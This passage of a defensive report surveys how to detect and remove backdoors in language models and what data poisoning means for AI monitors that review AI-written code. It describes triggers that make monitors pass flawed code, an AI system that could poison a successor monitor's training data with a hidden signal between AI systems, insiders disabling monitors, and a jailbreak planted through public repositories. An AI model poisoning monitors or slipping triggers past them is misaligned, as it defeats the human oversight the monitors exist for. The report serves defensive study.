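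The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments, scores them for all three signs, and gives the defender a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including some fine-tuned with adapters, and describes it as effective with a low false-positive rate.

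The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a commercial reviewer available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and open-ended behaviour such as writing insecure code is harder to detect. According to *ToxScreen*, extracting poisoned samples in this way assumes one fixed trigger phrase at the start of the prompt, and doesn't extend to triggers that change position or that the attacker has split up.

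This scanner should suit a code reviewer, because "approve" is a fixed output. But the fall in entropy would be small, because a choice between two verdicts has at most one bit to begin with, far less than an open-ended answer. If the backdoor was made by editing neurons directly, the scanner would also have no fragments of poisoned text to extract, because the model would have had none to memorise.

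### Screening adapters by their weights

An organisation that downloads an adapter may be able to check it for a backdoor without running any model. The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), stores its changes to the model in small matrices. Each matrix combines separate directions of change, and each direction has a strength called a singular value. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) proposes that backdoors concentrate this strength in a few directions, because linking a trigger to a response is a simple task.

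For example, if a hypothetical adapter has four singular values of 2, each direction has a quarter of the total energy (the sum of the squares), and the entropy is 2 bits. If another has values of 5, 1, 1 and 1, its first direction has 25/28, or 89%, of the energy, and the entropy is only about 0.7 bits. The second adapter would look suspicious if most others resembled the first.

The method combines several statistics of this kind and flags adapters that differ from the usual pattern. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports an evaluation on 500 adapters. The method's speed is useful to sites that host thousands of adapters and can't run long tests on each one. But a high score doesn't identify the trigger or the behaviour, and a harmless adapter with a narrow purpose, such as one that only teaches a model to answer "approve" or "reject", might also concentrate its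 changes. Screening the adapter also doesn't check the base model for backdoors.

Commercial screening is also beginning to appear. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models*, published in November 2026, describes a two-stage method for detecting backdoored adapters before deployment. CrowdStrike sells security products, so an independent comparison with the academic methods would be useful.

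### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A defender can also try to remove a backdoor without first finding it. Merging two models can do this, and ordinary further training sometimes weakens a backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes planting a second backdoor and then training the model to ignore it. If the two backdoors use the same internal mechanism, removing the second should damage the first.

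To check whether backdoors do share a mechanism, the researchers measured how each trigger changed the model's activations. They averaged the difference between the activations with and without the trigger over 50 examples, which gives a direction of change, Δ. They then compared two triggers using cosine similarity:

similarity = (Δ₁ · Δ₂) / (|Δ₁| |Δ₂|).

A similarity of 1 means that both triggers push the activations in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was between 0.8 and 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and between 0.6 and 0.8 for triggers of different types. All of these backdoors were meant to make the model comply with harmful requests.

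To remove the backdoor, the defender first fine-tunes the model to comply with harmful requests that contain a trigger the defender has chosen. The defender then fine-tunes it to refuse requests with the same trigger. In the main experiments, each step used 200 examples containing the trigger.

The table compares this method with five others on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The middle three columns give the success rate of the original, unknown backdoor. The last column gives the range of average helpfulness scores, out of 10, for the three resulting models.

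| Defence | Inserted text as trigger | Writing style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 93% | 78% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 58% | 88% | 24% | 5.3–5.4 |
| Removing the smallest half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Storing the weights less precisely | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW, which trains neighbouring layers to agree | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
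| BEEAR, which trains the model to resist internal disturbances | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

The dummy backdoor worked better than every alternative tested, and it also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. On a Mistral model, however, helpfulness fell by about half a point. The success rates come from 99 prompts and single training runs. Any answer without a refusal phrase counted as a successful attack, so a model that refused too much would also appear to be free of the backdoor. The helpfulness score only partly guards against this.

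Removal depends on knowing the backdoor's purpose. When Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor that made the model insult the user, removing it barely affected a backdoor for harmful requests. They didn't test the defence against attackers who know about it and design a backdoor with a different internal effect.

Someone defending a reviewer knows that the backdoor is meant to get flawed code approved, but it is unclear whether that is specific enough. A reviewer might process a missing password check and a memory error differently, in which case a dummy backdoor for one might not remove a hidden backdoor for the other. Anyone who tried this would also need to measure false alarms, because a reviewer that had simply learned to reject more code would appear to have lost its backdoor.

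Pruning, which deletes parts of a model to try to remove the backdoor, is less dependable. In the *ToxScreen* experiments, removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of backdoors for harmful requests from about 21% to 10%, but it also lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by about a quarter. For backdoors that made answers negative in tone, removing 90% of the model's parts raised the success rate from 46% to between 61% and 81%, even though the models' knowledge scores fell to chance.

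### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a model whether it has a backdoor doesn't normally work, because a model trained to produce a behaviour in response to a trigger doesn't automatically learn to identify the trigger from the behaviour. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this reverse connection.

They began by fine-tuning each model on reversed copies of its training examples, so that it had to predict the question from the answer. This had almost no effect by itself. They then used reinforcement learning. The model proposed a trigger, the researchers added it to ten test prompts, and the model earned a reward based on how often the proposal caused the bad behaviour. Shorter proposals earned more, because real triggers are usually short. With A as the share of successful tests and B as a length score from 0 to 1, the reward was

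R = (A + A × B) / 2.

A three-token proposal that worked in eight tests out of ten would have a length score of 0.95, for a reward of 0.78. A 30-token proposal with the same success rate would earn only 0.40. A short proposal that never worked would earn nothing, because the success rate, A, multiplies both terms.

Shen and colleagues tested this on five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. Before the reinforcement learning, the triggers the models proposed barely overlapped with the real ones. Afterwards, the average overlap was between 54% and 100%. The researchers then retrained the models to behave normally when the recovered triggers were present. The table compares the results with those from retraining on triggers found by gradient-based search.

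| What the backdoor does | Attack success rate before retraining | After retraining on gradient-search triggers | After retraining on the model's own proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 79% | 74% | 5% |
| Complies with harmful requests, installed with harmless-looking examples | 67% | 49% | 5% |
| Ignores limits on its subject matter | 85% | 70% | 5% |
| Writes gibberish | 100% | 100% | 5% |
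| Writes vulnerable code | 54% | 36% | 0% |

As a side effect, retraining made two of the models refuse more harmless requests. Their scores on XSTest, which tests for this, fell by 10 and 16 points. An AI code reviewer with the equivalent problem would raise more false alarms.

The vulnerable-code backdoor also behaved differently during reinforcement learning. Many ordinary phrases the model proposed also led to vulnerable code and earned rewards, though nobody had planted them. A weak reviewer might produce similar results, because many harmless phrases could make it more lenient.

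This method has a more serious limitation for a defender who has only the finished model, because it needs the original training data, poisoned examples included. Both the first stage and the final retraining use that data, and reinforcement learning failed when Shen and colleagues left the first stage out. The method therefore suits a company that trained its own reviewer on data it now distrusts, but not one that downloaded its reviewer. The defender must also know the target behaviour, and the researchers acknowledge that the method costs much more than traditional defences.

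### How the methods compare

| Method | Access needed | What it finds or removes | Tested on | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | Output probabilities | Fixed text produced by a backdoor | 153 language models, and later code models | Mistakes routine code for an attack |
| CodeScan | Output only, plus a named vulnerability | Vulnerable code that the model tends to write | 117 models, 7 to 34 billion parameters | Vulnerabilities that nobody named; some false alarms |
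| Self-feeding (Hasan and Hossain) | Output only | Recognisable malicious text | 6 models, 3 to 15 billion parameters | Missed one model |
| Ranking candidates (*ToxScreen*) | Output, plus a list containing the trigger | The trigger | 28 combinations of model and attack, 1 to 70 billion parameters | Unlisted triggers; models that are easy to mislead |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights | A ranked list of likely triggers | Models from 270 million to 14 billion parameters | Closed models; weaker on open-ended output |
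| Weight screening | The adapter's weights | Unusual adapters | 500 adapters | Doesn't identify the trigger or behaviour |
| Dummy backdoor (Iwahana and colleagues) | Weights and the backdoor's purpose | Removes the backdoor | Models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters | Backdoors with a different purpose |
| Trigger self-report (Shen and colleagues) | Weights, training data and the backdoor's purpose | The trigger, then removes the backdoor | 5 backdoors, 7 to 8 billion parameters | Can increase refusals of harmless requests |

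None of these studies reports a test on an AI code reviewer. The safety classifiers in *ToxScreen* are the closest, since they also assess potentially harmful input. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* examines another classifier, with 1.5 billion parameters, that detects prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a model's input). Poisoned adapters gave it a backdoor without lowering its ordinary accuracy.

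That backdoor's trigger was a reference to one technical standard. References to other standards in the same series also activated it, but identically structured references to other organisations' standards did not. A defender therefore doesn't need to guess the exact trigger, but testing only one example of each type of feature could miss it.

Ranking candidates is probably the simplest of these methods to try on a reviewer, because it needs only the reviewer's verdicts and so works on closed models. A tester could take 150 changes with known flaws, add 1,000 harmless features to each one at a time, such as formatting styles, library names and types of comment, and see which features increase approvals. This would take 150,000 reviews.

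If the reviewer normally approves 30% of those changes, the highest approval rate among 1,000 harmless features would be about 42% by chance alone. A backdoor that produced 92% approval would stand out. One that later training had weakened to 44% would rank near the top, but one at 35% would be hard to distinguish from harmless features. The tester could select the 50 highest-ranking features and try each on 1,400 new flawed changes, which would require 70,000 more reviews. Those 50 would almost always include the 44% trigger, but they would include the 35% trigger less than half the time. Both estimates assume that the original 1,000 features include the trigger or something close enough to activate the backdoor.

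## What poisoning means for AI monitors of AI-written code

Some companies use one AI system to check the code that another writes. The writer is usually a very capable coding agent, and the monitor is a model the company has more reason to trust, often an older or weaker one. If the monitor flags a change, the company blocks it or sends it to a person. Other changes get less human attention or none. This saves reviewers' time, but it's only safe if the monitor usually flags harmful changes.

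Anthropic described a monitor of this kind in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was using internally. A separate Claude model, Opus 4.6 at the time, checks proposed code changes for common errors, obvious vulnerabilities and differences between a change's stated purpose and its effects. People also review code before it enters Anthropic's shared codebases.

### Two reasons to trust a monitor

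A company can trust a monitor because the model is unlikely to scheme (secretly work towards a goal its developers never intended) or because nobody has tampered with it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call the second property integrity in *AI Integrity*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Evidence that a model is unlikely to scheme is not evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

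A small model downloaded from a public hub could be very unlikely to scheme and still contain a backdoor. The evidence against scheming is mostly about ability. A model that can't plan without writing its plan down, or keep a secret across many conversations, would struggle to deceive its developers for long. This is a good reason to choose a weaker model as the monitor, but a backdoor requires neither ability. CodeBERT is far too simple to scheme, yet 21 mislabelled functions were enough to make it pass flaws it would otherwise have caught.

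Anthropic's report concludes that Mythos Preview probably isn't concealing dangerous tendencies, because tests suggest that the model can't keep secrets reliably enough. But it expects backdoors from deliberate data poisoning to be "especially difficult to catch". To address those, it relies more on tests using real internal work, which is likely to include the situations that matter.

According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's August 2026 report now explicitly separates misalignment that emerges naturally in training from misalignment that someone engineered, for example by data poisoning. Anthropic's assessment still depends heavily on the claim that its models lack strong covert abilities. Even if that claim is correct, a monitor could still have a backdoor.

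### Testing the argument

The argument that poisoning undermines monitoring has four premises:

1. Someone or something supplies harmful code.
2. The monitor has learned to raise no alarm when a trigger is present.
3. The harmful code contains that trigger.
4. No other check stops the code.

A backdoored monitor does no damage if the code it reads is sound, and the flaws that an honest agent introduces by accident will seldom contain a rare trigger. An attacker therefore has to write the harmful code or get the agent to write it, unless the agent is scheming. One poisoned download could in principle corrupt both the agent and the monitor, since Li, Liu and colleagues put backdoors for writing code and for judging it into the same base model.

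As with reviewers, the evidence for the second premise is stronger for fine-tuned monitors than for general models that developers only instruct. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026) cites an experiment by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter, which does a similar job to a monitor. Anthropic also acknowledges that data used to train monitors is usually reviewed less strictly than other training data.

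The third premise rules out most potential attackers, because a backdoor helps only someone who knows the trigger and can get it into the code under review. The fourth depends on the project's other safeguards.

### Who could use a backdoor

In a separate post on AI integrity, Banerjee describes a trade-off in the attacker's choice of trigger. A trigger that appears in many codebases gives testers more chances to notice the backdoor, while an obscure one affects only the few codebases that contain it. He suggests that obscure triggers would suit an attacker who has already broken into a codebase and can add the trigger there. Someone with that much access may not need the backdoor, except to get later changes past review.

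Outside contributors to an open-source project can easily include a trigger in the code they submit, but they would have difficulty reaching the monitor's training data. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. This shows that an outsider can poison a production model through public code, but not that they can make a monitor give a false verdict on a particular flaw. If the monitor reads only code written by the company's own agent, the outsider also has to influence what that agent writes.

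Insiders face fewer obstacles because they may be able to reach the private fine-tuning data, study the filters that protect it, and later put the trigger in the company's code. Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers and insiders moderately likely, and note that the two overlap when a government recruits an employee. They think profit-seeking criminals are unlikely to try poisoning, since theft and ransomware pay better. The credential thefts of 2026 fit that judgement.

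Forethought's January 2026 research note, *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, describes how an insider who knew a password that removed a model's safety guardrails could use it to take over the monitoring models that might otherwise report them. A single backdoor in a widely used model could disable several monitors at once.

The third possible attacker is an AI system that helped prepare the training data. Anthropic's April report considers whether Mythos Preview could poison the data of later models, including future monitors. Anthropic expects it to be much easier to create data that corrupts a monitor under particular conditions than data that gives a successor hidden goals. But the model would have to write the code that generates the dataset without alerting existing monitors. It would also need a trigger that auditors won't use by chance but that will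 either occur naturally or serve as a signal between AI systems.

Anthropic rates its data review and monitoring as only a weak protection against poisoning. Automatic filters cover much but not all of its training data, and staff spot-check the data by hand. The main reassurance is that Mythos Preview shows almost no sign of a tendency to poison training data. A company that trusts its monitor because the monitor can't scheme should therefore also ask whether any AI system that wrote or edited the monitor's training data can.

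If triggerless poisoning has taught a monitor to ignore a whole type of flaw, the monitor will miss that flaw no matter who introduces it, even if an agent does so by accident.

### What a second reviewer adds

The obvious response is to use two monitors and stop a change if either raises an alarm. Suppose each misses 10% of flaws. If their errors are independent, they both miss

0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

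of flaws, so 100 flaws out of 10,000 get through instead of 1,000. Real models tend to make some of the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula, in which p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each have a miss rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.26, the chance that both miss the same problem is 0.01 + 0.26 × 0.09, or about 3.3%. The second monitor then catches 67% of what the first one misses, compared with 90% if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 1, it would catch nothing that the first one missed.

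Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open-weight models judge whether statements were true, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. The errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of classifier, it was higher for pairs from different families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. For ordinary mistakes, a second monitor's accuracy may therefore matter more than whether it comes from a different family.

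Different models also make some of the same mistakes when writing code. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), programs written by twelve models often failed on the same inputs, and majority voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. More accurate monitors may therefore be less independent of one another.

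A second model is still useful for finding vulnerabilities. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) shows that each model catches a somewhat different set. In *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (Zibaeirad, 2025), several models combined found 18% more of the flaws that span multiple files than the models found individually, on average. Requiring more models to agree before flagging a change reduces false alarms but misses more flaws. If any single alarm stops a change, two monitors that each independently flag 10% of sound changes will together stop 19% of them.

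The table assumes that each monitor misses 10% of ordinary flaws, but that a shared backdoor works every time.

| Pair of monitors | Ordinary flaws missed by both | Flaws with the trigger missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor, independent errors | 1% | 1% |
| No backdoor, correlation of 0.26 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| One has a backdoor, errors otherwise independent | 1% | 10% |
| Both have the same backdoor, errors otherwise independent | 1% | 100% |

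If one flaw in 10,000 contains the trigger, the pair in the bottom row misses about 1.01% of all flaws, compared with 1% for the pair in the top row. No realistic test would detect that difference. A company could measure the correlation on thousands of ordinary flaws and correctly conclude that its monitors make independent errors on such flaws, but both monitors would still miss any flaw to which an attacker had added the trigger.

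Checking the monitors for contradictions doesn't solve this either. Gorbett and colleagues paired each false statement with its opposite and looked for pairs where two models accepted both statements, which means the models share an error. This check needs no answer key, but it misses errors the models make consistently. If two models both accept 10 false statements in 100 pairs, and both also accept the true opposite in 6 of those pairs, the check finds only 6 of the 10 shared errors. A backdoored monitor that calls a flawed change safe and denies that it is unsafe would also pass.

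Using models from different companies protects against a backdoor better than these correlations suggest. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that a planted loyalty (a hidden tendency to serve a particular person or organisation) is probably not shared between AI companies, because an attacker would have to get into each one separately. Natural misalignment could well be shared, since every company faces the same technical problem. If he is right, having models from several companies check one another works better against tampering than against scheming.

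Banerjee gives two exceptions. One attacker might reach every major company, or one company might get so far ahead that no other model could usefully check its work. He thinks the second is more likely than not.

Several companies may train on the same public repositories, so an outsider could poison more than one AI reviewer without breaking into any of the companies. Different filters and later training would give the models some protection, but two review products with different brand names may still use the same base model. A buyer should ask vendors which base models they use and whether their fine-tuning data overlaps. Even if the answers are good, a buyer who uses two reviewers has to pay for both and deal with the extra false alarms.

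### Protecting the data and the weights

The simplest form of provenance for a monitor is a signed hash of the model's weights, which the user checks against the downloaded file. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend repeating this check while the model is in use. That would catch a model swap, in which an attacker replaces the approved model with a poisoned copy and bypasses every protection on the training data.

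A valid signature shows who supplied a model and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the training data was clean. Showing that requires a record of the data and of every filter or edit applied to it. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally also have developers keep snapshots from each step of training, but they expect the storage demands to be a serious obstacle. Weights are also difficult to check during training because they change constantly, so there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

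Forethought's note divides companies into three levels of preparation:

| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits the finished model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents anyone from swapping the deployed model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data | Yes | No | No |

In a note it calls rough, Forethought suspects that the leading AI companies are at Plan C. The note is mainly about future models that could help someone seize power, but the same three measures would protect a code monitor. A company that fine-tunes its own monitor on a few thousand examples could reach Plan A for that fine-tuning with much less effort than a frontier developer would need for a whole model.

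Some experimental evidence supports emphasising the data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted secret loyalties in Qwen models of three sizes. Auditors who could only query the models mostly missed the loyalties, even when they knew whom the models were supposed to favour. Monitoring the training data reliably identified the poisoned examples. But subtler poison can defeat that defence. Banerjee and Aarne report that in the Phantom Transfer experiments, a language model that knew exactly how the attack worked still failed to filter out the poisoned examples.

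A complete record would also allow a more thorough test. Banerjee proposes running the entire training set through the finished model and watching for bad behaviour. Because the poisoned examples contain the trigger, this could reveal both the backdoor and what activates it. The test would take a lot of compute for a frontier model but little for a monitor's fine-tuning data. The tester would need a reliable second opinion on each example, because a monitor gives the same "no alarm" output when it misses bad code as when it correctly passes good code.

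Restricting who can change the data makes insider attacks harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring several people to approve changes, storing data on systems that don't allow overwriting, and dividing knowledge of the filters between teams. They acknowledge that these measures slow work down. Dividing the knowledge could also produce worse filters and leave a few people with unusual power over the whole process. Senior staff may be able to override the restrictions.

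Tight restrictions can also hinder auditors. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an exercise in which auditors found a planted goal only when they had access to the model's weights and training data. Companies can reduce this conflict by separating permission to read the data from permission to change it, although auditors with read access could still leak information about the filters.

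Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights and other sensitive resources, but in April its security standard still didn't cover sophisticated insiders or the most capable nation-states. Data controls can also fail without an attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of Anthropic's training failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations leaked into the training data.

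Official guidance is less developed for tampering than for theft. RAND, a US research organisation, has published a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. They want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to produce voluntary guidance on it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends that governments buy AI from several vendors and get their evaluation tools from a different source than the models being evaluated.

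### Checking the monitor's work

A company can also assume that its monitor might be compromised and look for flaws it has missed. One way is to add known flaws to real code changes and count how many the monitor flags. Staff have to write convincing flaws and keep them out of releases. These tests can't reveal a backdoor if they don't include its trigger, but using the company's own code at least covers triggers that already appear there, such as a project name or formatting style.

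Random human audits don't depend on guessing the trigger. A person reviews a random sample of changes, including those that raised no alarm, ideally without knowing the monitor's verdict. If a company audits a share a of its changes and the auditor recognises a share h of flaws, the chance of catching at least one of k flawed changes is

1 − (1 − ah)^k.

If 5% of changes are audited and the auditor recognises half the flaws, a single malicious change has a 2.5% chance of being discovered. An attacker who submits 20 malicious changes has a 40% chance of being caught, and one who submits 100 has a 92% chance. Audits therefore work better against sustained abuse than against an attacker who needs to succeed only once, for whom they are a poor defence. A company that merges 1,000 changes a week would need 25 hours a week for these audits, at half an hour each.

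Catching one malicious change can be worth much more than stopping that change, because it can prompt a search for others. Anthropic expects this to happen even if it detects only a small percentage of attempts to sabotage its research. This works only if the damage is reversible, which it isn't if someone has already used the first missed flaw to steal customers' data.

Some checks don't use a trained model, so poisoned training data can't change their results. Anthropic automatically tests security rules, for example by confirming that two machines that shouldn't communicate over the network can't. These tests are easy to repeat but cover only the rules that someone thought to write down. Static analysis can cover a whole codebase, but it also checks only for the rules it was given.

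These checks lose some of their independence if an AI system writes them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which test suites written by language models mirrored the mistakes of the models that wrote the code. Someone other than the coding agent should therefore write the most important tests, and the agent shouldn't be able to change or delete them without approval. The same paper argues that AI review needs a fixed reference, such as a precise specification of what the code must do, because without one both its approvals and its objections are unreliable.

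Formal proof applies that idea most strictly. An engineer states a property in mathematical terms, and a proof checker confirms that the code has it for every possible input. A poisoned model could help write the proof without weakening the guarantee, because the checker would reject an invalid one. Writing the specification takes skill and time, so formal proof is most practical for small, critical pieces of code. It also covers only the properties in the specification, so a proof that a login function always returns an answer doesn't show that the function checks the password.
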